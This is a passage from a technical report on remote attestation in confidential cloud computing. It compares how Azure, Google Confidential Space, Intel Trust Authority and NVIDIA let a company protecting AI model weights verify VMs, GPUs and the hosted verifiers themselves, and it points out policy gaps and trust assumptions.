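Azure also issues a certificate for each AK. A verifier could check only that certificate and ignore the hardware report, but it would then rely entirely on Microsoft, because Azure's certificate authority could certify a key that had never been inside a confidential VM. A verifier that takes the AK from the runtime claims and checks the hash doesn't need the certificate.

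Eisoldt and colleagues verified the certificate against a key they found in an Azure FAQ, but they describe the certificate authority behind it as poorly documented. They also couldn't find out how the paravisor generates the AK or whether the process is random. If it isn't, someone who knows the method might be able to work out the private key, and the AK would still pass verification against the hardware report.

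#### The vTPM's saved state

A physical TPM stores its secrets inside the chip, but a vTPM has to save them to a file, which Azure keeps outside the VM while the VM is off. Encryption prevents the host from reading the file, but as Eisoldt and colleagues point out about vTPMs in general, it doesn't by itself stop a host from replacing the file with an older copy.

Loutfi (2023), writing for Canonical, argues that persistent storage of this kind makes the customer trust the cloud again. Canonical responded with a version of Ubuntu for Azure whose vTPM saves nothing and generates new keys at every boot. This suits servers that don't need to keep secrets between boots, which could include an inference server that downloads encrypted weights and then requests the key each time it starts. The change removes the risk from the saved file, but the customer must still trust the paravisor because the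 vTPM's code comes from Microsoft.

In Azure's confidential containers, by contrast, Eisoldt and colleagues found that privileged containers could request reports directly from the AMD hardware, and that each report included a hash of the customer's policy on which container images and commands to allow. However, a small Azure-supplied system inside the VM enforces the policy, and its source code was also closed. The customer could prove which policy Azure's software had received but had to trust the software to enforce it.

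### OpenHCL and the production measurement

On October 17, 2024, Microsoft announced OpenHCL, a new open-source paravisor (Perezvargas, 2024, *OpenHCL*). It consists of a Linux kernel and programs written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Phoronix's *Microsoft Open-Sources Rust-Written OpenHCL For Running Confidential Intel/AMD VMs* reported that it had taken five years to develop and was already in use on Azure. It was probably used in ordinary VMs, since Eisoldt and colleagues found in March 2025 that Azure's confidential VMs still ran a closed-source paravisor.

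The first confidential VMs with OpenHCL were a new Intel TDX series, which Microsoft released for general use on February 26, 2026. The AI company may not benefit yet, because Azure's H100 confidential VMs have AMD processors. It would need to ask Microsoft which paravisor those VMs use.

Publishing the paravisor's source lets outsiders look for bugs and back doors, which is an improvement on a closed paravisor. But it doesn't prove that a customer's VM runs the published code. To check that, the customer would have to rebuild the paravisor and get the same measurement that the processor reports.

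The file format makes this possible in principle. OpenHCL comes as an IGVM file, which packages everything needed to launch a VM. QEMU's *Independent Guest Virtual Machine (IGVM) support* explains that the format is deterministic, so a developer can calculate the VM's launch measurement when building the file. Quarkslab, a security company, notes that anyone can build the OpenHCL image from source or download a prebuilt one.

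The customer would also need to know which source revision, compiler and settings Azure uses in production, and building with them would have to produce an identical file. The UEFI firmware has to match too, because the hardware report covers it. A prebuilt download isn't enough, since Azure may run a different build. In its release announcement, Microsoft promised more transparency and verifiability but gave no procedure for matching a rebuilt image to the production measurement. Without that information from Microsoft, a customer can read and compile the code but can't confirm that their VM runs it.

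Microsoft is also working on the problem. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a presentation by Azure's chief technology officer, describes reproducible builds and a public ledger called Microsoft Signing Transparency. A protected build system compiles the code, and Microsoft enters the code and its measurements in the ledger, which it can't later alter. Customers and auditors can check what is running against the ledger. If the ledger covered the paravisor, a special version for one customer would either have a public entry or produce a measurement with no entry. But the presentation describes the system as a way to audit Microsoft's service code, so customers would need to confirm that it includes the paravisor in their VM.

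A ledger entry shows that Microsoft has publicly committed to a version. Someone still has to examine that version, and for closed code that means an auditor with access to the source.

### Microsoft's plans for a smaller TCB

On November 18, 2026, Microsoft announced a different approach that reduces the amount of software a secret's security depends on. Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* describes three products planned for future releases.

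This relies on a new generation of "child capable" VMs, in which the customer runs a parent VM that starts one or more smaller confidential VMs inside its own allocation. AMD's hardware protects each child's memory from the parent and measures the child's initial state. A key service can then release a secret directly to a child whose measurement it has approved. Microsoft's *ECas_cc_v5 and ECads_cc_v5-series (Preview)* describes an earlier generation, which is already in preview.

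Confidential enclaves, the second product, will let a developer put one sensitive component in a child VM with a minimal system around it. The third will do the same for individual pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes manages.

The AI company could use an enclave for the program that requests and holds keys, and keep logging tools and administrators' accounts in the parent. The weights are harder to separate, because the inference software and the GPU driver both have to handle them. The parent also controls the enclave's network traffic, storage and running time, so it can cut the enclave off, and the enclave has to authenticate every message that passes through the parent.

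This would help most against attackers who get in through the customer's own software. Whether it reduces the need to trust Microsoft depends on who supplies the minimal system in the child and whether the customer can reproduce its measurement. A small closed component is easier to audit than a large one, but the customer still can't inspect it.

Microsoft has a technology preview for large models that runs on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin servers without virtual machines. The TCB includes the whole host operating system, which the customer controls, but the design excludes the UEFI firmware. Without a guest VM, the system should not need a paravisor. In a demonstration planned for Microsoft's Ignite conference, a small local verifier checks the evidence before four GPUs load a model with 397 billion parameters. NVIDIA makes both the CPUs and the GPUs in these servers, and all the evidence traces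 back to an NVIDIA root certificate, so a customer would be trusting Microsoft less and NVIDIA more.

### Checking an Azure VM from outside

Customers don't have to use Azure Attestation for their own decisions. Microsoft's *Attestation* presents a self-built verifier as a supported alternative, using certificates from a cache that Azure maintains. Intel Trust Authority can also appraise Azure's TDX machines, and a tutorial from Intel (2025) shows how it checks the vTPM.

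Intel's client collects a TDX quote and a TPM quote from the VM. Intel appraises the TDX quote as usual, then checks the signature on the TPM quote using the public half of the AK, which it takes from the runtime data that accompanies the TDX quote. According to the tutorial, Microsoft's paravisor creates the AK, and vTPM verification fails if the TDX evidence is missing.

Intel's token can then include the PCR values, which Azure's sample token omits. It can also include the startup event log if the customer asks for it. The AI company's key service could therefore require a particular kernel, for example.

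Even the TDX quote reaches Intel through Azure's software. The open-source library documented in docs.rs' *Crate az_tdx_vtpm* gets a hardware report from the vTPM and sends it to Azure's metadata service, which VMs use to get information from the cloud. The service returns a quote signed by the quoting enclave. Azure can't forge that signature, but it could refuse to supply a quote, which would prevent any outside verifier from appraising the VM.

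The attestation depends more heavily on the paravisor. Intel can use the launch measurement to detect a paravisor that the customer hasn't approved, but it can't judge whether an approved one is trustworthy. If an approved paravisor recorded the PCR values of a clean boot while a modified kernel was running, its AK would sign them, the hash in the TDX quote would match, and Intel would put the false values in a validly signed token.

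## Google Cloud Attestation and Confidential Space

Google Cloud Attestation is Google's hosted verifier for confidential VMs on its own cloud. Confidential Space, one of the products that use it, runs a single approved program on data whose owners want to hide it from the machine's operator. The program and the files it needs are packaged as a container, which runs on a locked-down operating system that Google builds. Because Google supplies everything beneath the container, its verifier can check the whole startup and identify the container in the token, whereas Azure's sample token covered only the early stages of startup.

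Google released Confidential Space for general use in March 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes*. It added support for Intel TDX in March 2025 and for NVIDIA's H100 in April 2026.

### From startup to token

The security company NCC Group has assessed Confidential Space twice for Google. Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki (2022), in *Confidential Space Security Review*, describe how a VM on an AMD processor gets its token:

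1. The operator starts a confidential VM with Google's Confidential Space image. The VM's virtual TPM (vTPM) receives an attestation key and a certificate for it, signed by Google.

2. As the VM starts, the firmware and boot loader record hashes of the kernel, its settings and the file system in the vTPM's registers, the PCRs.

3. A Google program called the launcher downloads the container. It compares the operator's settings with a launch policy that the container's author has attached to the image. The policy can limit which environment variables the operator may change, for example.

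4. The launcher records the container's digest, which is a hash of its image, in PCR 13, along with its arguments and environment variables.

5. The launcher gets a 128-bit nonce from the verifier. The vTPM signs the nonce and the PCR values, and the launcher sends them to the verifier with logs of everything measured.

6. The verifier follows the vTPM's certificate to Google's root and checks the signature and nonce. It replays the logs to confirm that they produce the signed PCR values, then compares the values with a database of reference values that Google maintains.

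7. If everything matches, the verifier returns a token that lasts an hour. The launcher saves the token in a file that the container can read, then starts the container.

Google's verifier issues no token if any check fails, which is stricter than Intel's default. Google Cloud says its verifier applies policies that Google maintains, whereas Intel's and Microsoft's services also accept policies from customers. Google's customers therefore have to enforce any conditions of their own when they read the token.

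The Confidential Space image comes in two variants, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*. The production image disables remote access, so the operator can't log in. The debug image is for testing and lets the operator see inside the VM, but it can get attestation tokens too.

### How much depends on Google's vTPM

The steps above apply to AMD SEV, AMD's original memory encryption for virtual machines and the predecessor of SEV-SNP. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* divides the three technologies by where their measurements come from:

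| Technology | What measures the VM's firmware | What stores the later boot measurements | Google's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | The firmware itself | Google's vTPM | Software attested |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's security processor | Google's vTPM | Hybrid |
| Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module | Intel's TDX module | Hardware attested |

With SEV, the processor encrypts the VM's memory but contributes nothing to the attestation evidence. Google writes the firmware that measures itself, runs the vTPM that stores and signs the measurements, and certifies the vTPM's key. Azure's vTPM runs inside the confidential VM, where the hardware protects it from the host, but Google's host software manages its vTPM from outside the VM. Someone who controlled that software could presumably make the vTPM sign the measurements of a clean startup while the VM ran something else. Google Cloud says the benefit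 of hardware attestation is that it prevents such forgery.

The SEV evidence can reveal little about Google's part of the system. For example, PCR 0, the register for the firmware, does not depend on the firmware's code. Google publishes a program that calculates the register's expected value by starting from zeros and extending it with the hashes of three inputs: the text "GCE Virtual Firmware v2", a short record of the memory-encryption technology, and four zero bytes. If Google changed the firmware but left the version number at 2, PCR 0 would stay the same. With SEV-SNP and TDX, the hardware hashes the firmware itself, so any change alters the launch measurement.

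SEV-SNP customers can use the hardware's launch measurement, the vTPM's measurements or both. Only the vTPM covers the boot loader and the kernel, so a relying party that wants to know which operating system started must still trust Google. Confidential Space doesn't support SEV-SNP. For ordinary confidential VMs, Google's documentation is inconsistent about SEV-SNP support. Google Cloud lists SEV-SNP as supported by the verifier, but the documented tokens have no value for it, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* states that the service supports only SEV. That statement is probably out of date, since newer documentation includes a sample token for TDX.

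TDX removes the vTPM from the trusted computing base unless the customer's software needs a TPM. Intel's hardware attests to the measurements from the firmware onward, but Google still supplies the expected firmware value.

The kind of evidence the AI company gets depends on which machine it chooses. Google's confidential H100 machines use Intel TDX, while its newer machines with Blackwell GPUs, which became generally available in August 2026, use AMD SEV. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) quotes a customer that chose the Blackwell machines because it needed "hardware-signed attestation" for both the CPU and the GPU. The GPU signs its own report, but Google classifies the CPU's attestation as software-based.

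### Reading a token

Google Cloud publishes a decoded token from July 2024 for a container with the web server nginx. The table shows its main claims.

| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Google's attestation service | The issuer, which is the same for every customer |
| `aud` | A placeholder name | The relying party that the token is for |
| `iat`, `exp` | 3,600 seconds apart | The times of issue and expiry |
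| `hwmodel` | GCP_AMD_SEV | The technology that protects the VM |
| `swname`, `swversion` | CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE, 240500 | The operating system and its version |
| `dbgstat` | disabled-since-boot | The VM has the production image |
| `support_attributes` | LATEST, STABLE, USABLE | Google's support level for that image |
| `image_digest` | A SHA-256 hash | The exact container image |
| `image_reference` | A location ending in `nginx:latest` | Where the launcher downloaded the container |
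| `args`, `env` | A start command and six variables | How the operator launched the container |
| `project_id`, `zone` | A project, us-central1-a | The customer's project and the VM's location |
| `google_service_accounts` | One account | The Google Cloud identity that the workload runs under |

The debug claim has two meanings. In a Confidential Space token, it describes the operating system image. For ordinary confidential VMs, Google Cloud defines it as the debug status of the hardware and omits it on AMD SEV.

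Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* says an image keeps the LATEST support attribute for about a month and recommends against requiring it for long-running workloads. The launcher fetches a new token every hour, so if a policy required LATEST, a training job that started with the newest image could lose access to its data when Google released another one. Debug images have no support attribute, so requiring STABLE also excludes them.

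#### The date of the firmware

Tokens from TDX machines also give a firmware status and date. According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the status shows that the firmware was up to date with Intel's reference values when Google began rolling it out, but doesn't guarantee that Google's fleet remains up to date with Intel's current values.

This matters most in the weeks after someone discovers a flaw. Google Cloud announced vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware in its *Confidential VM* release notes on February 10 and August 11, 2026, while they were still being fixed. Under Google's definition, a machine awaiting such a fix could presumably keep the good status it had at the last rollout, even after Intel has marked its firmware as out of date.

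Google's newer tokens for ordinary TDX machines contain the processor type and the version numbers that Intel's list uses, so a relying party can look up the status itself and choose between Intel's early and standard editions. The documented Confidential Space tokens contain only the status and the date. A company that uses Confidential Space can reject tokens whose dates are too old, or get its token from Intel Trust Authority instead.

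The newer tokens also include the launch measurement, which would reveal a change to Google's firmware. But Google Cloud tells customers not to use that value in access policies, because firmware updates can change it at any time. Customers who follow this advice keep their workloads running through updates, but they lose the only check that would alert them to new firmware before they release a key to it.

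#### The GPU claims

Confidential Space supports one H100 per VM, so a model that needs several GPUs can't run in it. The attestation token contains the GPU's unique identity, its driver and VBIOS versions, and its confidential-computing mode. The mode is ON when the protections are fully active and DEVTOOLS when the same workflow runs with them disabled.

Google Cloud notes that the mode claim attests only to the GPU driver, not the whole device. This partly complements NVIDIA's evidence, which covers the GPU's firmware but not the kernel driver in the VM. Google can vouch for the driver because secure boot allows only signed drivers to load. But Google's documented claims include no equivalent of NVIDIA's `measres`, the result of comparing the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's manifests. A company that wants that result must get it separately from NVIDIA's service or a local verifier.

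### Two companies and one workload

Suppose the AI company and a bank want to adapt the company's model to the bank's records. The company won't show the bank its weights, and the bank won't show the company its records. They agree on a training program, review its code and build it into a container. The AI company will operate the VM.

Each company encrypts its data with a key in its own Google Cloud project. Neither can give the VM a permanent password for its key, since the operator might copy it. They use workload identity federation instead, which lets Google Cloud accept an identity from an outside issuer and exchange it for temporary credentials. Google Cloud describes the setup, which in this case works as follows:

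1. The bank creates a workload identity pool in its project and registers Google Cloud Attestation as an issuer whose tokens the pool accepts.

2. The bank writes a condition that the token's claims must satisfy. It then allows identities that pass to decrypt its records, either directly or through a service account, which is an identity for software.

3. The AI company does the same for its weights, with its own pool and condition.

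4. The AI company starts the VM, and the launcher obtains a token.

5. The training program presents the token to Google's Security Token Service once for each pool. The service checks the signature and the condition, then returns an access token that lasts up to an hour.

6. The program uses the two access tokens to decrypt the weights and the records, trains the model and saves the result where the companies have agreed.

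A careful condition for the bank might look like this, with the digest and account name filled in:

```
assertion.swname == "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE"
&& assertion.hwmodel == "GCP_INTEL_TDX"
&& "STABLE" in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes
&& assertion.submods.container.image_digest == "sha256:DIGEST"
&& assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == "ON"
&& "SERVICE_ACCOUNT" in assertion.google_service_accounts
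```

The digest is the bank's main protection. If the AI company added even one line to the program to copy the bank's records elsewhere, the digest would change and the bank's pool would reject the token. The AI company can't loosen the bank's condition, because it has no control over the bank's project. Both companies still depend on Google, which in this arrangement runs the VM, the verifier, the token exchange and the key store.

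### Conditions that let the wrong workload in

A bank that required only `swname` would accept any container running in Confidential Space. A stranger who knew the name of the bank's pool could write a container that printed the records and run it in their own project. Checking the issuer's name would not prevent this, as with Azure's shared providers.

Checking `image_reference` is less strict than checking the digest, because whoever controls the repository can later attach the sample's `nginx:latest` to a different image. Unlike a digest check, a signature check allows image updates without a policy change, but it accepts everything the key's holder ever signs.

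A policy without the STABLE line admits the debug image, because that image's tokens also have the software name CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE and the correct container digest. The AI company could then start the approved program on a debug image, log in and read the bank's records from memory.

If the condition doesn't specify the hardware, the operator can choose an AMD SEV machine, and the evidence then depends on Google's vTPM. The value of `hwmodel` can also be GCP_SHIELDED_VM, Google's name for a VM with secure boot and a vTPM. Such a VM presumably has no memory encryption.

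The operator can also misuse the approved container if its behavior depends on outside input. For example, if the training program reads its output location from an environment variable, the operator can redirect the trained model without changing the container's digest. The container's author can forbid this in the launch policy, or the bank can check the `env` claims. The service account line addresses a similar problem, in which someone else runs a copy of the container under their own account.

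### Relying parties outside Google Cloud

If the AI company keeps its weights key on its own servers or with another cloud provider, the container can request a token with a custom audience, which names the relying party that will receive the token. Google added this option in December 2023.

Google Cloud requires the workload, not the relying party, to choose a token's audience. Otherwise, a dishonest relying party could request a token addressed to a bank and use it to impersonate the workload to that bank. For the same reason, a custom token can't have the audience that Google's own token exchange uses.

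The relying party can supply up to six nonces. Even with a nonce, an attacker in the middle could relay a genuine token from the real workload, which is the problem that SecretVM's certificate fingerprint addresses. Google addresses it by deriving a nonce from the encrypted TLS session. The workload and the relying party each calculate this value, and the relying party compares its result with the one in the token. An attacker in the middle would have a separate session with each side, so the values would differ and the comparison would fail.

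The relying party can check the token's signature in two ways:

- An OpenID Connect (OIDC) token works with most existing login software. The relying party downloads Google's current public keys and finds the one that signed the token. Google replaces these keys often, so the relying party has to keep contacting Google, which can see its network address.

- A PKI token carries a chain of three certificates. The relying party compares the root with a copy it saved earlier, checks the chain and then checks the signature. It can do this offline, and it exposes its address to Google less often.

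The PKI token lets a key service keep working when it can't reach Google's key server, which suits a company that guards model weights on its own premises. The disadvantage is that the certificates last longer than the OIDC keys. Google's validation steps cover the certificate chain and the certificates' dates but not revocation, so if someone stole the signing key, an offline relying party might keep accepting forged tokens until it learned of the theft some other way.

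Both types of token need checks beyond the signature. Google's sample program for OIDC tokens checks the signature and validity times, then prints the claims. A developer who copied it without adding checks for the audience, nonce and digest would accept a token from any Google customer's VM.

Amazon's cloud, AWS, can use Google's tokens directly. Google puts some of the claims, including the digest, support level, project and zone, into tags that AWS access policies can test. The documented tags don't include the container's arguments, environment variables or service account. A company that keeps its key at AWS therefore has to use the launch policy to stop the operator from redirecting the output. Google's example AWS policy checks the digest, audience, software name and STABLE support level, but not the project, so it would accept the same container from anyone able to run it.

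Since May 2026, a container on a TDX machine can also request its token from Intel Trust Authority through a different local address. Lugani and Narjala present this as separating verification from the cloud provider.

### The NCC Group assessments

Gazdag and colleagues at NCC Group spent 68 person-days in 2022 assessing the AMD SEV version of Confidential Space before its public release. They found no security vulnerabilities in the components they examined. The assessment excluded side channels, physical attacks and collusion by the container's author. They reviewed the source code of the program that requests tokens, but tested the verifier only from outside.

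The second assessment, *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025), ran from May 5 to June 2, 2025, and took 34 person-days. It examined a version of Confidential Space that combined Intel TDX, Intel Trust Authority and AWS's identity service. In this design, Google runs the VM, Intel verifies it, and AWS holds the data and the keys. The consultants reviewed the launcher's source code, inspected the operating system, tested the exchanges with Google's and Intel's verifiers, and drew up a threat model.

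They reported seven low-severity issues and five informational ones, with none rated medium or higher. Most of the low-severity issues concern what an attacker could do after getting into the VM. Most processes ran with full administrator rights and without sandboxing. The operating system included AppArmor, a tool for restricting programs, but had no rules for it to enforce. Google had disabled the debug image's SSH server and other remote-access tools in the production image but had not removed them.

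One of the low-rated findings matters more for trust in Google than its rating suggests. The Experiments program receives configuration data from outside the VM and runs with administrator rights. It is written in C++, which is prone to memory errors, and lacked several common protections against them. Pey and colleagues warn that an attacker, perhaps an insider, who exploited such a process could read the container's memory. They found no flaw that would allow this. But Confidential Space is supposed to keep Google's staff away from the data, and the configuration data provides a route from Google's internal network to a privileged program running beside it. The measurements would still look normal during such an attack, because the program is part of the approved image.

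#### A stolen token works elsewhere

The consultants also tested whether a token works outside the VM it describes. They wrote containers that leaked their tokens, then sent a leaked token from an outside computer to Google's Security Token Service, which returned an access token valid for 3,087 seconds. They used the access token to obtain credentials for another service account, the kind that can decrypt users' data in Google's tutorial.

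NCC Group classed this as informational because the approved container would not normally leak its token. Azure's key release handles this better because it encrypts the released key so that only the VM can decrypt it. Pey and colleagues suggest that Google accept a token only from the network address of the VM that received it.

Leaks become easier if the policy admits debug images. The threat model describes an operator who runs the correct container on a debug image, takes its token and uses it to get the data from AWS. A policy that checks for STABLE prevents this, but the consultants worried that readers of Google's documentation might not realize how important the check was. They listed no existing control against a policy that omitted the check.

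#### How far the result reaches

Pey and colleagues' threat model suggests that using Intel's verifier and AWS's storage still leaves some trust in Google, although they conclude that it "eliminates the need to place implicit trust in Google". Intel's service relies on reference values that Google signs and, in this design, on policies that Google also signs. An insider who could alter them might get modified firmware approved. NCC Group recommends requiring several people to approve each change, which would help, but those people would also work for Google.

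The report also argues that an attacker who compromised Intel's verifier would need an accomplice at Google. That is true if the attack relies on altered firmware in a Google VM, but it doesn't seem true if the attacker could make Intel's service sign a token of their choice. AWS decides based on the token, so a forged token with the right claims would be enough, without any VM.

The review did not cover Intel TDX or the internals of either verifier. Google commissioned the review and supplied the documentation. The result is good evidence that the launcher and the operating system had no obvious serious flaws in mid-2025, but it doesn't show whether Google's verifier applies its policies correctly.

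### Checking the CPU and the GPU together

Neither NCC Group assessment covered GPUs. CENSUS, the security company that tested Intel's and NVIDIA's services on Google's early-access H100 machines, used ordinary confidential VMs rather than Confidential Space. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports that Intel's composite attestation didn't work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems, so the testers had to connect the two attestations themselves:

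1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the VM. The program creates a key pair and a certificate for encrypted connections.

2. The program requests a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate. The client checks the quote and its measurements.

3. The client connects to the program again and confirms that it presents the same certificate. The connection must then end inside the VM that produced the quote.

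4. The program generates another nonce, confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in developer mode, and gets a token from NVIDIA's service. It sends the token to the client over the encrypted connection.

5. The client checks NVIDIA's token against its own policy and uploads its workload over the same connection.

The program in the VM chooses the GPU's nonce, so the GPU result is only as reliable as the client's check of the VM's software, as with Intel's composite attestation.

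CENSUS also tried to reproduce those measurements. The testers built their own Ubuntu boot image and predicted the value of one TDX register exactly. They matched the launch measurement using Google's tool, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, so the match showed only that the VM had the firmware Google had signed. They rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the expected hash. Intel offered no comparable way to rebuild the TDX module, the software that isolates the VM, so the testers had to accept its measurement as given.

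The testers found a bug in Intel's hosted verifier and reported it to Intel. CENSUS doesn't describe the bug in detail but uses it to argue that clients should compare the values in Intel's token with those in the original quote. A client that skips this comparison relies on the service instead of the hardware. To make the comparison in the passport pattern, the client has to ask the VM for the quote as well as the token.

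Practical problems could also push a customer toward weaker checks. When CENSUS installed version 565 of NVIDIA's driver instead of the recommended 550, the VM crashed, so a policy requiring the newest driver would have rejected every working machine. Google's documentation for confidential VMs lists another known problem, in which GPU attestation can fail with a mismatch in measurement record 9. While Google and NVIDIA work on a fix, Google Cloud tells customers to stop the VM completely and start it again, because a reboot from inside the VM doesn't help. A customer who sees the mismatch should withhold the key until the GPU passes.

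## Whether a hosted verifier can itself be verified

A token gives the verifier's conclusion but doesn't show how the verifier reached it. An administrator of the verifier's servers might alter the program to skip a check, or copy its signing key and forge tokens. The companies that run these services usually address this by running the verifier in a TEE too. The hardware should then keep administrators out of the verifier's memory, and customers should be able to attest the verifier before they rely on it. In practice, the amount customers can check varies widely.

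| Service | Where it runs, according to its operator | What customers can check | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | SGX enclaves | The enclaves' quotes, through an audit report on a token | Intel describes no way to inspect or rebuild it |
| Azure Attestation | An SGX enclave or an AMD SEV-SNP confidential VM | A quote in the signing certificate, where the service uses SGX, and a public log of builds | Open to government customers |
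| NVIDIA's NRAS | An enclave of an unnamed type | NVIDIA describes no check | NVIDIA describes no access |
| Google Cloud Attestation | Google's instructions for validating tokens don't cover this | The token's signature, certificates and claims | Google's instructions don't cover this |

NVIDIA advertises that NRAS runs in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud". But NVIDIA doesn't name the hardware, publish a measurement or explain how to get the enclave's evidence, so customers can't check the claim. Google provides even less information about its verifier, which NCC Group's consultants tested only from outside. Intel and Microsoft provide evidence that a customer can examine.

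### Intel's Faithful Verification

Trust Authority consists of several small programs, or microservices, and Intel runs every one that helps to produce a token in an SGX enclave. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) explains how a customer can audit a token:

1. When a microservice starts, Intel saves its enclave quote, its identifier, the collateral and the current policy requirements in a database backed by a ledger.

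2. When Trust Authority issues a token, it lists the instances that worked on it in a section called `verifier_instance_ids`.

3. The customer gives the token and an API key to Intel's command-line tool, which requests an audit report from Trust Authority.

4. Trust Authority looks up the instances in the ledger and returns their quotes, along with a "permitlist" of approved measurements. The enclave that issues the report adds a quote of its own.

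5. The tool verifies the quotes on the customer's computer, using Intel's quote-verification library and data from the PCS. It also compares each microservice's measurements with the permitlist. A microservice that passes both tests is "faithful".

Intel's sample report covers three microservices, including one that verifies quotes and one that handles appraisal. They registered on February 2, 2023, and the report is dated February 7, so the quotes were five days old. Intel promises evidence that each enclave matched its policy "at the exact time the token was generated". A quote from startup doesn't fully show that, and the report's permitlist is the one that applied when the microservice registered.

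A key service could run the audit before releasing a key, but each release would then need additional answers from Intel. Intel presents the tool as optional, and the audit is better suited to investigations. Intel keeps the data for only two years, so a company that discovered a leak in the third year could no longer request a report. Companies should therefore export reports as they go and keep them. The exported files contain the full quotes.

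#### What the audit leaves to Intel

Intel writes the permitlist. Each entry contains a hash of the enclave's code, a hash of the key that signed it and a version number, so a customer can't learn from the entry what the program does. If Intel approved a version with a back door, that version would pass the audit. A version with an accidental bug, such as the one CENSUS found in Intel's hosted verifier, would presumably pass too.

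Intel also supplies the tool as a finished program. Its instructions for checking the download use the signing certificate from the same zip file as the program and don't include a check of who issued it. Someone who replaced the whole zip file could therefore make the replacement pass the check. Customers can write their own tool to check exported reports, since Intel offers its DCAP software under an open-source license, according to Intel's *Attestation Services*.

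Even a tool that customers build themselves needs Intel's collateral. The instructions use version 3 of the PCS interface, one of the two that Intel was retiring, so customers probably have to substitute a newer address. Some SGX flaws also require fixes in the enclave's software, and a quote can't show whether those fixes were made. The tool reports these cases as "SW_HARDENING_NEEDED", and Intel states that it has made the fixes.

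The link between the token and the enclaves is less clear, because Intel doesn't explain how the quotes in the report relate to the key that signed the token. If the quotes aren't tied to that key, someone who stole it could copy the instance identifiers from a genuine token into a forged one, and the audit might pass. Customers who plan to depend on Faithful Verification should ask Intel about this.

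Intel does not describe any public source code for the microservices or a procedure for rebuilding them. It has made this possible for another enclave, the quoting enclave, which CENSUS rebuilt from source and found to have the expected hash. Without the same access to the microservices, a customer can confirm that Intel ran a program on Intel's list but cannot determine what that program was.

### The quote in Azure's signing certificate

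Microsoft puts its proof about the verifier in the certificate that relying parties already download to check tokens. According to the documentation for one of Microsoft's programming libraries, the enclave meant to keep Microsoft's staff out also holds the token-signing key.

The signing certificate is self-signed, so no certificate authority vouches for it. It contains an SGX quote instead, and Microsoft describes four checks:

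1. The relying party uses the certificate to verify the token's signature.

2. It extracts the SGX quote and verifies it locally, up to Intel's root.

3. It hashes the public key that verified the token and compares the result with the data field in the quote. A match proves that the enclave presented this key.

4. It compares the quote's MRSIGNER value with the one that Microsoft uses for Azure Attestation.

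The third check provides the link missing from Intel's description. It still relies on the enclave's code to generate the private key safely and never export it, just as a customer relies on the paravisor to protect the vTPM's key.

An SGX quote contains two identifying hashes. MRENCLAVE is a hash of the program that the processor loaded, and MRSIGNER is a hash of the key that the developer used to sign the program. The fourth check compares MRSIGNER, which is convenient because it stays the same when the software is updated. But the check is weaker than it looks, because any enclave that Microsoft signed with the same key would pass, including an old version with a known flaw or a special version for one customer.

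Customers have to file a support request to get the correct MRSIGNER value. Microsoft gives them two months' notice before changing the value and stops using the old one a month after the new one takes effect.

Developers are unlikely to do all of this unless they set out to. Microsoft's sample code includes two checking programs. The one that runs on any platform prints "True" for the token's signature, issuer and contents, but doesn't examine the verifier's enclave. The other, which runs only on Windows, adds the second and third checks. Microsoft's description of it doesn't include the fourth, without which a quote from anyone's SGX enclave would pass.

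According to Microsoft's library documentation, the check also works only in regions where the service runs in an SGX enclave, but the documentation doesn't list those regions. Elsewhere the service may run in an AMD confidential VM, and Microsoft's four checks, as written, don't work there. To find out which it uses, the AI company would have to download its own provider's certificate and see whether it contains an SGX quote.

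Microsoft lets government customers see Azure Attestation's source code through its Code Center Premium tool. The AI company presumably doesn't qualify. A qualifying government could look for back doors, but it would also need a way to confirm that the source code produces the measurement in the certificate.

The enclave doesn't control everything that affects its verdicts. When Azure Attestation appraises customers' machines, it uses Intel data from a cache that Microsoft runs, and this cache also defines the minimum security level for Azure, according to Microsoft. Someone who controlled the cache couldn't forge Intel's signed data, but they might be able to withhold an update, and doing so wouldn't change the enclave's quote.

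### Where the checks end

Attesting a verifier is somewhat circular. To check Azure Attestation's quote, the AI company needs Intel's root certificate, current collateral and a reference value, so it has to perform an appraisal itself, the job it wanted to outsource. If it sends the quote to a second hosted verifier, it then has to decide whether to trust that one.

Using a hosted verifier that must itself be verified isn't entirely circular, because checking the verifier is less work than replacing it. Azure Attestation handles several kinds of evidence from many machines, but to check it, the company has to understand only one kind of quote from one service. The company can also check a signing certificate once and then accept every token signed with that key until Microsoft replaces the key. This division of labor is reasonable, but the company still has to trust a chip maker's root key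 and somebody's account of what a measurement represents.

The root key's importance depends on who runs the verifier. Azure's customers gain real protection because Microsoft can't produce Intel's signature. A dishonest Microsoft employee would need a stolen Intel key or an accomplice at Intel to fake an SGX quote. Quotes from Intel's Trust Authority also lead to Intel's root, so they don't protect customers against Intel. If Intel were willing to certify a false key for a customer's machine, it could do the same for its own verifier. Faithful Verification still helps against an intruder or a single administrator who has access to the verifier's servers but not to Intel's root key.

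The measurement has the same problem as the one for Azure's paravisor, because someone has to rebuild the program from source to learn what code the hash identifies. If only the vendor can rebuild it, the customer is comparing the hash with a list that also comes from the vendor.

With public source and reproducible builds, customers could share the work of checking the verifier. Most would never read the code, but one competent reader who found a back door could warn the rest. This works only if everyone gets the same program, which a public log can help establish.

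### What a public log adds

Microsoft announced a preview of its Signing Transparency log in November 2025. Microsoft says the log is now generally available and covers Azure Attestation, Managed HSM, Azure's confidential ledger and the log's own software. Its list does not include the paravisor.

When Microsoft builds a new version of a covered service, its build system signs a statement about it. For an SGX service, Microsoft's example statement includes the source code's commit hash, the build number, MRSIGNER and MRENCLAVE. The log checks that the signer is allowed to make entries for that service, adds the statement and returns a receipt.

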